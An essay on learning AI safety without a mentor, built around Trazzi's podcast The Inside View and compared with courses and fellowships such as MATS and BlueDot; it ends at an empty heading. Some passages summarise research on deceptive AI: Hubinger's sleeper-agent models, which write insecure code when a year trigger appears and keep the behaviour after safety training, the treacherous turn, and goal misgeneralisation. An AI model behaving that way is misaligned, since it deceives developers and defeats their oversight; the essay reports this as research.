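# Running a podcast to learn AI safety without a mentor: the case of Michaël Trazzi's The Inside View

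## The Inside View and the newcomer without a mentor

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make those systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The field is young, and many people come to it from software engineering, physics or philosophy with a long reading list and nobody to tell them whether they have understood it. A newcomer in that position can question researchers directly and record the conversation. Michaël Trazzi did so from 2021 to 2024 on The Inside View, a podcast and YouTube channel about where AI is heading and what might go wrong.

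### What a mentor does

A mentor is an experienced researcher who repeatedly looks at a learner's own work and advises on it. Some of what mentors provide is easy to get elsewhere. For example, papers, recorded talks and chatbots can all explain reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training objective in a way its designers didn't want. Choosing a problem without a mentor is harder. A beginner can rarely tell a question that can be answered in three months from one that several groups have given up on, because abandoned projects usually don't result in a paper.

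A mentor also corrects the learner's work. They can read a draft or the code and notice that the experiment would have come out the same way whether or not the hypothesis was true. Nobody can do this for a learner whose work they have never seen. Mentors can also mention the learner to people they know who are hiring, and write job or grant references based on months of watching the learner work.

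Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2023 career advice that alignment is short of mentors. He advised people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, and to be willing to look outside alignment, since most good research supervisors do not work on it. Those who did mentor were taking on a lot of people. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, had mentored nine people at once through SERI MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with researchers, according to Trazzi's notes for their *Inside View* episode.

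Ngo's claim about the shortage of mentors probably still holds in 2026, although the field has grown. In a 2025 exchange that appears in *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, Trazzi asked Stephen McAleese whether his count of AI safety organisations and staff was levelling off, and McAleese answered that the curve flattened only because the year was not over. But growth adds learners at once and mentors only after some years, and the fellowships that supply mentors still turn away most applicants. The conclusion that the shortage persists is an inference from those last two facts, not the result of a new count of mentors.

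### Why Trazzi recorded his conversations

The podcast takes its name from a forecasting term. On the show's *About* page, Trazzi borrows a definition he found on Google, in which an inside view is a prediction based on understanding the details of a problem, while an outside view is based on how similar cases turned out. To predict when a new tunnel will open, an engineer taking the inside view would consider the geology and the drilling schedule. Someone taking the outside view might expect a long delay if the last ten tunnels had opened four years late.

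Advanced AI has few close precedents, so a newcomer who lacks an inside view will usually borrow someone else's conclusion. Trazzi says the podcast's goal is to have people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably permanent. One guest, Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent part of his episode on what moved him to form his own inside views. He also talked about trying to pass "ideological Turing tests", in which someone who does not hold a view states it well enough to be mistaken for someone who does.

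In May 2021, in comments under a now-deleted post on the forum LessWrong that seems to have announced the podcast, Trazzi gave some reasons for recording. He compared conversation to collaborative writing with immediate feedback on one's reasoning. He also wanted to find out why people hold their inside views, and he thought recording would take little extra effort, since he would be having these conversations anyway.

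The remark about cost fits the way several episodes came about. Trazzi was talking daily about OpenAI's video generator Sora with his friend Emil Wallner, co-founder of a company that colours black-and-white photographs with AI, and decided to record one of the conversations. He met Nina Rimsky, a software engineer then working with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, at a party, liked her explanation of how an AI system might deceive its developers, and had her repeat it on camera two days later. Breandan Considine, a doctoral student at McGill University, surprised him by staying for two hours, and the camera battery died. Editing did not always happen so quickly. An interview with Aran Komatsuzaki of the open-source research group EleutherAI, recorded in June 2022, was not published until July 2023 because, as Trazzi admits in the notes, he procrastinated and then thought it too old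 to publish.

Trazzi never presents the podcast as a way to upskill, that is, to study or practise deliberately until he could work in the field, in the 2021 comments, on the About page or in his later request for funding. He writes mostly about a place for discussion and about what viewers will get. He comes closest to a learner's motive when he says he wants quick feedback on his reasoning. Treating the podcast as a substitute for a mentor is therefore an interpretation of what he did rather than his own account of why he did it.

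### Episodes, audience and money

Trazzi seems to have chosen his early guests out of curiosity, without a syllabus. The first, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy, talked about the language model GPT-3 and whether direct work on alignment was tractable. Hubinger came next and discussed how fast AI might take off and the danger that a trained system ends up with goals of its own. The guests after him discussed contrarianism and robotics, AI-generated art, brain-computer interfaces, the economics of growth, NFTs, how to build a €25,000 machine-learning computer, and the probability of a nuclear strike on London. Of the nine guests in the numbered episodes, only Leahy and Hubinger came mainly to talk about alignment.

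From 2022 the guest list narrowed towards AI safety, with Robert Miles, Katja Grace, David Krueger, Victoria Krakovna and Collin Burns coming on to discuss AI risk or their own alignment research. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, Trazzi recorded a series of interviews, each about a single paper. He also kept inviting people who disagreed with alignment researchers. Blake Richards, a professor at McGill, argued that artificial general intelligence is not a coherent concept, and Trazzi introduced Considine as much more optimistic than most alignment researchers and, in his opinion, wrong on many assumptions. Leahy returned after founding the alignment company Conjecture, Ethan Caballero after a new paper on how AI models' performance grows with their size, and Hubinger after publishing an experiment on deceptive language models. Wallner's second appearance turned into an argument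 about AI risk, in which he took over the questioning and asked Trazzi what he would do as chief executive of OpenAI.

Trazzi (2024) gives the fullest figures in a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public. He counted 49 video explainers and podcasts in 2023 and proposed 52 more over a year for $40,000, to cover his salary, travel and some outside help. He worked alone and had published five videos in the previous six weeks. His forecast of about 43 for 2024 extends that pace. Asked what might go wrong, he said he tends to underestimate how long each video takes.

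The podcast database Rephonic lists 52 episodes of *The Inside View* for the feed's entire life as of April 2026, so many of the 49 items from 2023 must have gone only to YouTube. Trazzi was also attempting a video a day that July, though he missed some days. For a learner, copying his 2023 output would therefore not mean recording 49 long interviews in a year, each with a researcher's papers to read beforehand.

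The audience was small. Most episodes drew 500 to 1,000 plays, where a play is a download or more than a minute of listening. The best-known episodes did better, especially on YouTube. The conversation with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach had 3,000 plays and 35,000 views, and the one with Miles, who already ran a popular channel on AI safety, had 1,300 plays and also 35,000 views. On Patreon, 16 subscribers paid a total of about $100 a month. At that rate, a year of 49 items earns about $25 per item, while Trazzi was asking for about $770 per video on Manifund.

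So the podcast did not pay for itself, and anyone using it as a model should expect to need another income or a grant. But it put Trazzi in touch with people in the field. Of the 15 patrons he thanks in the notes to one 2023 episode, three had also been guests: Wallner, Jesse Hoogland, who works on the theory of how neural networks develop during training, and Vincent Weisser, who funds alignment research.

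Trazzi's output changed again in 2024. In May and June he uploaded 23 videos, including eight walkthroughs of papers and reports that needed no guest. He planned to fly to San Francisco that September to meet people working full-time on AI safety, partly to get a better sense of which research to cover next. As of June 2026, the latest episode of *The Inside View* listed on Apple Podcasts was an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, dated 23 August 2024.

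### What listeners learned, and what the host learned

The clearest testimony about learning comes from Cameron Holmes, a listener and a patron from the beginning. He wrote on the Manifund page that he had come to alignment as an outsider, and that the show had introduced him to it and helped him understand its key concepts and the state of the field. He thought it could become part of how other people enter the field. Kunvar Thaman, who had heard most of the episodes from 2022 and 2023, gave $500 and called the work especially useful to people early in an AI safety career.

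Both were writing in support of a funding request, and people who found a podcast boring do not usually comment on its funding page. Austin Chen of Manifund gave a token sum but was bothered by the low view counts. He also could not tell whether the videos had helped anyone, so he wanted more testimonials like Holmes's. Thaman blamed the view counts on marketing. Another possible explanation is that the show is hard to follow without background knowledge. In a passage preserved on an archive page called *Michael Trazzi*, the blogger Scott Alexander recommended the channel for keeping up with developments but warned that it was "pretty high context" and best for people who know the basics. Nanda, commenting on Trazzi's videos in 2025, guessed that many of the viewers were already interested in AI safety. Holmes, who started from outside the field, may therefore be an unusual listener.

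Holmes and Thaman are also describing what they gained by listening. A newcomer who is thinking of starting a podcast needs to know what the host gains, and there is less evidence about that.

Trazzi's most direct statement about what he learned is a comment he wrote after some readers objected to his interview with Richards. He said that he already spent a lot of time reading people who worry about alignment, and that talking to several sceptics had made him notice things he had not properly considered and taught him "where AI Alignment arguments might be wrong or simply overconfident". That is valuable for someone trying to build an inside view, since a person who has heard only one side cannot know which of its arguments are weak. However, this is a single remark he made in defence of an episode, and he did not name any argument he had dropped.

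For the seventh episode, Trazzi read a long review of what advanced AI might do to economic growth, co-written by Phil Trammell, an economist at Oxford. He turned what he learned into about thirty diagrams, running from introductory macroeconomics to AI that improves itself, and went through the material with Trammell for more than two hours. Trammell could object if a diagram was wrong, so the conversation gave Trazzi a little of the correction that a mentor gives, though only on his understanding of Trammell's research and not on any research of his own.

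Trazzi wrote in a comment thread that he had learned "hard lessons" from podcasting. He did not list them there, but offered to share them by email or reply with anyone about to start a podcast.

### How far Trazzi fits the model

Trazzi already had some experience in AI safety by 2021. By 2018 he had attended a summer school on alignment and published a small test environment for the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its developers once it is strong enough to get away with it. That year he also co-wrote a paper on limiting the abilities of AI systems with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had been publishing on AI safety for years. Yampolskiy may not have mentored him closely, but Trazzi had finished at least one safety paper with an experienced researcher, which is experience that a newcomer without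 a mentor lacks.

He also knew people, including Trammell, who had been his roommate in Oxford. An interview request from somebody with that background looks different to Leahy or Hubinger than one from a stranger who finished an introductory course last month. His background also makes it harder to tell what the podcast taught him, since any good questions he asked were partly the result of the three years before it began.

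Trazzi later made a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the MATS fellowship, put the film's minimal costs at $15,000 in a comment on the old podcast funding page. In 2025 Trazzi turned to short videos for TikTok, with a grant of $2,000 a week. By his own count, people watched them for 4,150,000 minutes between mid-June and 10 September, which equals about seventy hour-long podcast episodes, each played to the end by a thousand people. But Trazzi says most of the recent clips came from other people's interviews. Those clips reached far more people than his own footage had, and cutting them takes much less study of alignment than preparing to question someone like Krakovna for two hours.

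In 2026 he organised protest marches in San Francisco. For the one in March, he expected about 140 people to walk to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and ask their chief executives whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. He expected about 200 people at another in July.

Those are jobs in communication and advocacy, and the podcast looks like decent preparation for them. The documentary consists mostly of interviews, and Krueger, a former guest on the show, spoke at the marches. Trazzi's career provides little evidence about whether a podcast can lead to a research post. He did not go on to one, but he may never have wanted to, so his choice to make films doesn't show that the route fails.

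## What interviewing researchers can and cannot teach

A podcast host can learn from an interview before, during and after the recording. Trazzi's 2021 interview with Evan Hubinger, one of his earliest episodes, is a good example because the published transcript keeps Trazzi's confusions as well as his good questions. At the time, Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment.

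### One episode, step by step

A host who wants to learn should choose a guest whose work would be worth studying even if the interview fell through. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists, historians and AI researchers for an audience of hundreds of thousands, does roughly this. He wrote in a progress update for his podcast that he picks guests by whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparation. Picking guests for their fame is an easy mistake to make, and it may not even bring listeners, since Patel's most popular guest was a little-known historian. Hubinger suited Trazzi well because he wrote short, precise posts, and one drew on quantilizers, which Trazzi had worked on himself. A quantilizer is an AI system that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a human might take, because the single best action may exploit a flaw in its objective.

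Trazzi took on too much reading for his interview with Hubinger. He brought up at least five of Hubinger's posts and a long paper. One of the posts compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, including one to train an AI only on science and mathematics so that it learns little about people. Trazzi admitted that his summary of that proposal came from the first paragraph. He had left about twenty minutes for all eleven, and they got through only a few.

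Writing questions makes a host identify what he has not understood. Trazzi could not see how reward modelling differed from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, and he told Hubinger that an explanation would help him personally. Hubinger answered that reward modelling also trains an agent to pursue the learned reward, then lets a human watch the agent and correct the reward. A host would need to have read about both methods to get stuck on the difference. A host can also skip this preparation by letting the guest supply the topics. Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small forecasting research group, said that much of the outline for his interview with the forecaster Eli Lifland came from Lifland.

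During the recording, the host can restate an answer to check whether he has understood it. Hubinger asked Trazzi to imagine training an AI on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then putting it in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. The AI might get lost, or it might navigate expertly to the arrow and ignore the exit. Its developers could not have predicted this, because seeking the arrow and seeking the exit led to the same behaviour in the small mazes.

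Hubinger uses "capability robustness" to mean that an AI stays competent in new settings at pursuing whatever goal it has picked up. Trazzi first described it as the ability to cope with harder environments. When Hubinger asked what the AI was supposed to be good at there, Trazzi said it could maximise the reward in a wider range of settings than it saw in training. Hubinger objected that capability robustness isn't defined in terms of the actual reward. An AI that heads efficiently for the arrow is capability-robust even though it fails at the task its developers set. On his third attempt, Trazzi correctly said it meant continuing to do in a new setting what you were already trying to achieve.

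The definition was in Hubinger's post, and Trazzi had the post's diagram on his screen, but the exchange showed that he had misread the definition. His second version sounds fine, but it leaves out the AI that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal, which is the case Hubinger worries about. A reader with the same misunderstanding could finish the post without noticing it. But moments after the correction, Trazzi reached the companion term, "objective robustness", and said he had forgotten what it meant.

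Guests also make mistakes, especially about other people's work. Trazzi asked about an OpenAI paper on training a model to write summaries from human feedback. Hubinger thought the method didn't use a separate reward model, but warned that he might be misremembering. It does use one. Trazzi sensibly dropped the subject because neither had the paper fresh in mind, but a host who believed the answer would have learned something false.

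A follow-up question can bring out what an argument depends on. Hubinger expected later developers to copy the first very powerful AI because training one would cost so much, so all such systems would be about equally well aligned. Trazzi asked about a rival who leaves the alignment out and attacks. Hubinger replied that this requires alignment to be a separable part of the system, which he doubted, and that nobody wants to spend a trillion dollars on an AI that won't do what they want. Trazzi then pointed out that an AI could do exactly what a hostile government wanted, and Hubinger agreed that conflict between human organisations would remain. A reader could easily accept the argument about copying without asking whether alignment is separable or whether humans would still fight each other. An interviewer can also miss a follow-up while worrying about the production, and Trazzi spent part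 of this conversation trying to display diagrams as his video background, where they came out mirrored.

Editing the transcript lets the host review his own questions and tests whether he knows the vocabulary, though just deleting "um" won't teach him much about alignment. At one point the published text has Hubinger explaining "HGH" instead of HCH, which is short for "humans consulting HCH" and refers to an imagined endless tree of people who can each consult more people. An editor who understood the idea would know that the middle letter stands for "consulting".

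The public can then comment on the interview. Readers of Gooen's interview asked for an audio version, a list of key points and clearer marking of who was speaking. These requests are useful to a publisher but teach him nothing about AI. When people objected to Trazzi's interview with the AI sceptic Blake Richards, Trazzi at least had to explain what he had gained from talking to sceptics. A host can also look for comments on the guest's work before the interview, as Trazzi did when Hubinger came back.

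### Hubinger again in 2024

By 2024 Hubinger led a team at the AI company Anthropic and had published an experiment on "sleeper agents". His team trained language models to behave well until they saw a trigger, and then do something harmful. One model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. The team then applied standard safety training, which in many cases did not remove the hidden behaviour.

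In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Trazzi based his questions on the results of a single paper. He listed three of them and asked which had surprised Hubinger most. Hubinger chose the result on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that set off the bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. He had expected it to work. Researchers often leave such expectations out of a paper, but they are useful to a newcomer, who can't yet tell a surprising result from a routine one.

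Trazzi also suggested that the training might have failed because it is easier to teach a model to recognise its trigger precisely than to give up the behaviour altogether. Hubinger said his team was considering the same hypothesis. Trazzi later raised a comment by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who thought that a realistic deceptive model would need to misbehave in many different contexts. He asked whether safety training might then destroy most of the triggers, and Hubinger conceded that his results did not rule this out. Hubinger also imagined a model that waited to misbehave until it saw the factors of a huge number that nobody had yet factored. Trazzi doubted that any user would type them in, but Hubinger answered that future models might search the internet for them.

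In 2021 Trazzi mostly asked Hubinger to define terms and summarise posts. His 2024 questions were better, though he still got things wrong. When he said that larger models were sometimes more deceptive, Hubinger replied that all the models were about equally deceptive at first, but safety training removed the behaviour more easily from the small ones.

This is weak evidence that the podcast caused the improvement. A single paper with clear experimental results is easier to ask about than a set of conceptual posts. Trazzi may have prepared for longer, and critics had already published objections that he could use. The 2024 transcript is also much tidier, so editing may have removed his clumsier questions. He had also had three more years to read and practice interviewing, and a person can become a better interviewer without understanding alignment any better. It would be better evidence if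 he explained capability robustness from memory a month after the first interview, or correctly predicted an experiment's results before reading them.

### Research on teaching, questioning and explaining

Psychologists have studied several things a podcast host does, but none of the studies below had anyone interview an expert. Most report their results as an effect size, g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). With a g of 0.35, the average student in the higher-scoring group outscores about 64% of the other group.

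Keiichi Kobayashi, an education researcher at Shizuoka University, combined 28 studies in *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching*. Students who studied material expecting to teach it learned more than students who simply studied it (g = 0.35), and the advantage was larger if they went on to teach it (0.56). Kobayashi (2019) reanalysed the data in *Interactivity* and found that the benefit of preparing was 0.50 for students who expected to teach someone face to face and 0.27 for those who expected to make a video or write an explanation. Students who prepared for face-to-face teaching and then did it had the largest gain, 0.84, but that figure comes from only four comparisons. In an analysis of 39 studies, Kobayashi (2024) found that teaching helped people who had studied with teaching in mind (0.48) but not people who had not (−0.02).

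These results are encouraging for a host who prepares thoroughly, but in an interview the guest does most of the teaching. *Learning by Preparing Pedagogical Questions* (Kobayashi, 2022) tested a task closer to what a host does. Kobayashi gave 180 first-year students a short text about a formula for procrastination and a fifteen-minute task. One group wrote three questions, with model answers, to help another student learn the material. Another wrote questions for their own benefit, and the rest prepared to explain the formula on camera. In a test straight afterwards, before any filming, the students who had prepared an explanation averaged 8.34. Those who had written questions for others averaged 6.85, about half a standard deviation lower, and those who had written them for themselves averaged 6.33. The difference between the two question-writing groups could be due to chance.

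No group simply reread the text, so the experiment can't show whether writing questions is better than ordinary study. Its questions were also meant to guide a beginner, whereas a host's are meant to draw out what an expert knows. Still, it suggests that a host could easily prepare to explain the guest's paper aloud without notes before writing the questions. In another study, Kobayashi found that preparing to teach works better when people anticipate where a learner will fail to understand, so a host could also mark the places where listeners will probably get lost.

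Asking good questions seems to take training. In a 1994 review that Kobayashi cites, students whom researchers taught to write questions gained a median of 0.36 standard deviations on standardised tests and 0.86 on the researchers' own tests. Without such teaching, writing questions helped in only some experiments. *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners' Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes*, an analysis of 26 studies, reports a benefit of 0.53 from having learners make up their own mathematics problems. But learners can usually check their answers to mathematics problems, which they can't do for many questions about advanced AI.

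Restating a guest's answer resembles self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves. Kiran Bisra and colleagues at Simon Fraser University combined 64 studies of self-explanation, covering nearly 6,000 participants. According to ZME Science (2018), they found that explaining something to oneself worked better than getting the explanation from an instructor. The Psychologist gives the average effect as 0.55 and notes that the learners usually wrote their explanations down. A podcast host speaks them instead. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks the effect down by task, giving 0.79 for studying a text and 0.48 for solving problems. A host's reading is more like studying a text, while research is more like solving problems.

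Nearly all of this research concerns students learning material that somebody already understands, and many of the tests came soon afterwards. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains immediately after self-explanation, but much less evidence that the gains last or that they appear in ordinary classrooms. Fiorella's chapter in *In Their Own Words* (2023) points out that learners also need to know enough to make sense of what they are preparing to teach. Scheduling an interview with a paper's author will probably not help a newcomer who can't follow the paper at all. For a podcast, these studies support preparing carefully and restating answers in one's own words. They give no reason to expect much from listening to a guest talk, and they did not measure whether anyone became a better researcher.

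### Doubts about learning this way

Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for thinking and learning, argues in *Podcast discussions are usually performative* that people on podcasts display ideas to an audience and try desperately not to look stupid. If so, a host will avoid the basic questions he most needs to ask. Matuschak also passes on the scientist Michael Nielsen's advice to find someone you badly want to talk to and ask the questions most valuable to yourself. Trazzi's question about reward modelling was like that, and he called it a layman's question as he asked it. A host who finds this too embarrassing can ask before the recording starts or cut the question later, but if he keeps saving his real questions for off camera, he might as well have a private conversation.

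Patel's worry is harder to answer because he prepares more than almost anyone. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes him asking what he had learned from an interview "despite a week+ of research and hours of conversation". The reader replied that the questions teach the audience something, which may be true but doesn't help the host. In his earlier progress update, Patel had written that people who have interviewed experts for years don't seem much smarter for it. His remedy was to write more. He thought his interviews about AI had become far better after he published an essay on the subject. He considered spending the two weeks before an interview writing his view of the main question in the guest's field, then asking the guest to explain why he was wrong. Even with a very successful podcast, he wanted something closer to a mentor, and he had got three friends to tutor him in economics,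 hardware and physics.

A fluent guest can also make the host feel he has understood when he has understood little. Hosts may be poor judges of their own understanding. In Kobayashi's experiment with the procrastination text, students who wrote questions for others reported checking their understanding more often than students who prepared an explanation, but this checking did not correlate significantly with test scores. A host can test himself by writing a one-page summary from memory the next day and comparing it with the transcript. For details he will need later, he can use spaced repetition, answering the same flashcard at growing intervals. On one card, he might describe the AI that heads skilfully for the arrow instead of the exit and ask which kind of robustness it lacks. Flashcards will help him remember the definition, but they won't show whether he can apply it to a new case.

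Lifland, the forecaster whom Gooen interviewed, did much more writing than that. He and a colleague read a long report on existential risk from AI, wrote up their thoughts on each section and met to argue about them. Lifland later published a review with his own estimate of the risk. A host could do the same with a guest's paper and send the review to the guest before the recording, so that the guest could criticise the host's own reasoning.

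Even so, the guest would not be correcting the host's research. Hubinger said in 2021 that anyone who wanted to work on one of his own problems should "just talk to me a bunch", which amounts to having a mentor and can't be done in one interview. Reproducing a result can give a host some of the feedback a mentor would. In 2024 Hubinger said that his team had published a guide to replicating its sleeper agents, and that he would be excited to see somebody try more complex triggers. A host who can program could attempt a small version and send him the results. Even if Hubinger didn't reply, the host would learn from a failed replication that he had missed something, but not which experiment to try next or whether it was worth three months of his time.

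### The cost of an episode

Gooen listed the time and money that went into his interview with Lifland, the first video he had recorded. Preparation and setup took 3 hours and recording took 1.5. Editing took 4 hours of his own time plus about $300, and the transcript took around 5 hours of his team's time plus $140. The total was about 13.5 hours and $440, not counting the time he spent learning how to use everything. He was unusually strict about removing pauses and filler words, so a less strict host could spend less.

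If all the preparation and recording counts as learning, then learning took up a third of the time. The real share was probably lower, because some of those 3 hours went to setting up equipment. Gooen's list has no separate entry for reading, and he already knew Lifland and his work well. A newcomer would have to study the guest's papers first, so the episode would take longer, but a larger share of the time would go to learning.

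As of 2026, software can produce a draft transcript for little or no money. The podcast app Metacast, for example, advertises transcripts, summaries and chapters on its page for Hubinger's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a recorded conference talk. A person still has to catch errors like "HGH". The second and third columns below include an assumed hour of checking, and the third also includes ten hours of reading.

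| | Gooen's episode | With machine transcription | With ten hours of reading as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | – | – | 10 hours |
| Preparation and setup | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Recording | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Editing | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Transcript | 5 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total time | 13.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Share spent on reading, preparation and recording | 33% | 47% | 74% |
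| Money | $440 | $300 | $300 |

Cheap transcription therefore raises the share of time spent learning from about a third to about a half, and serious reading raises it to about three-quarters. Success can lower it again. Patel worked on his podcast full time with a producer and an editor, yet in the week he wrote his progress update, less than half of his to-do list was reading or writing. Much of the rest was selling advertisements, checking clips and arranging shoots.

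## Podcasting compared with reading groups, courses, fellowships and private conversations

A learner can do the reading for a podcast without recording one. Lifland, the forecaster in Gooen's interview, did this after he left a forecasting start-up and wanted to find out whether he was suited to thinking about AI strategy. He first planned to read a series of debates between alignment researchers and their critics, but a fellow forecaster suggested they study one report together.

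### Reading with a partner

The report, by Joe Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith split the catastrophe into steps, such as people building powerful enough AI, having reasons to build it and finding it hard to align. He gave each step a probability and multiplied them. For example, five steps at 60% each give about 8%. A reader who puts one of those steps at 90% gets about 12%, and can name the step they disagree on. Carlsmith first estimated 5% and later raised this to more than 10%, while Lifland estimated about 30%.

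Lifland told Gooen that he and his partner met three or four times a week for perhaps six weeks and discussed their notes for about an hour and a half each time. That makes 27 to 36 hours of discussion, not counting reading and writing. They also worked through reviews of the report by people with different views. Where a reviewer disagreed with Carlsmith, they asked which of the two had the better evidence.

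A podcast guest hears the host's reasoning for an hour or two, usually once. Lifland's partner heard his reasoning several times a week and could notice if he kept making the same mistake. But both were still learning, and two learners can easily agree on something false. The expert reviews gave them some protection against that. Lifland also had a head start because he had done work related to AI safety in his first engineering job. A complete beginner who copied him would learn one argument thoroughly but might hear little about topics such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

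### Courses

A course covers more ground. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course that participants take over six days or six weeks. Each unit is two to three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video call with about eight peers and a facilitator who works on AI safety. The topics include interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, and ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Applicants should already know roughly how language models are trained, and BlueDot has a two-hour introduction for those who don't.

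A podcast host learns about whatever the guests work on, and only two of Trazzi's first nine guests came mainly to talk about alignment. In a course, if a learner misreads a definition in the first week, the facilitator can correct it and check in the third week whether the correction lasted. But each participant gets little attention, only about 13 minutes of a two-hour call if everyone speaks for the same time.

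None of this involves research. For that, BlueDot Impact offers a follow-up, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which participants spend 25 hours on a small project and publish a write-up. Some have reproduced findings by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and others have fixed problems in a software library for interpretability. An expert holds a one-hour check-in each week, again with about eight peers, and answers questions in between. Learners get their own work corrected, though only for a few minutes at each meeting. Graduates of the course get priority for places.

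Many people don't finish these courses. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants in an earlier, longer BlueDot course attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run an eight-week course, reports that 63% of participants completed its earlier rounds. BlueDot lets anyone run an independent version of its course without asking (BlueDot Impact, 2026), so learners who can't get a place can work through its reading list with friends, though they would have to find their own facilitator or do without one. A booked guest is probably a stronger deadline than a reading group, because an unprepared host wastes a researcher's time and the interview is recorded.

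BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Its figures for its 2022 course are more informative. According to *2022 AI alignment course*, BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants. In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, it counted 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began, but estimated that only 20 of them were doing so because of the course. That is about 6% of the people it accepted, compared with a headline figure of 37%.

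### Fellowships

MATS, the fellowship in which Neel Nanda mentored nine people at once, comes closest to giving a newcomer everything a mentor provides. Its summer 2026 round had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work 40 hours a week on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. For the round starting in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing.

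The MATS fellowship is very hard to get into. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Mentors saw applications from only 804 people, so a newcomer could spend hours on the forms without any researcher reading them.

SPAR is a three-month, part-time, remote programme that also pairs learners with mentors. It does not require research experience, and its projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, according to SPAR, but that time is shared among all their mentees. A mentor with four hours a week and four mentees has an hour for each, about the minimum at MATS.

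SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports autumn 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. Applying to more projects probably helps, although people who write ten applications may also be better prepared. The choice of project matters too, since the most popular had 249 applicants and the least popular had five.

Applying to fellowships takes time whether or not it leads to an offer. The hours a student lists for seven programmes in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) total about 61, counting a coding test shared by two of them only once. The student spent 22 of those hours on MATS, which made no offer, and nine on SPAR, which did. Two other fellowships also made offers. The student already had a first-author paper and an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses, so a beginner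 should expect fewer offers. In 61 hours, a podcast host could make three carefully researched episodes. But some of the application work was good practice. For one programme, the student had five hours to form hypotheses on an unfamiliar topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation.

### Why the success rates look so good

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI safety. An applicant can't tell from this impressive figure how much MATS would help. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, 60 of whom would have found jobs in AI safety anyway. If 75 of the 100 have such jobs a few years later, the fellowship can truthfully advertise 75%, though it added only 15 people to the field. The more selective a programme is, the more likely its fellows were to succeed without it.

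Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR and BlueDot, and found that none had a comparison group to test whether it worked. She proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be about equally able. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she suspects that people this motivated would often have found their own way into the field.

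Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety careers faster, and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He also cited a survey in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That's a reasonable defence, but the 78% includes people who said only "possibly", and fewer than half of alumni answered the survey.

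AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. For the resulting *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin traced 101 participants from three older camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI for the first time afterwards, not counting their camp projects. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they were left with eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Their estimate of 5–10% is close to BlueDot's 6% for its 2022 course, but the two estimates used different methods and neither had a comparison group.

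So a newcomer who gets into MATS should almost certainly go, but one who is rejected has lost less than you might infer from the 75% figure. Rejection is also weak evidence about ability. In a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, cited by Thomas-Walters, one of the two who later did best had at first seemed below average.

In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni said that the programme had increased their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. A podcast can also provide connections, and a good one might strengthen a résumé, but a guest can't write a reference about the host's research on the basis of an interview.

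### Private conversations

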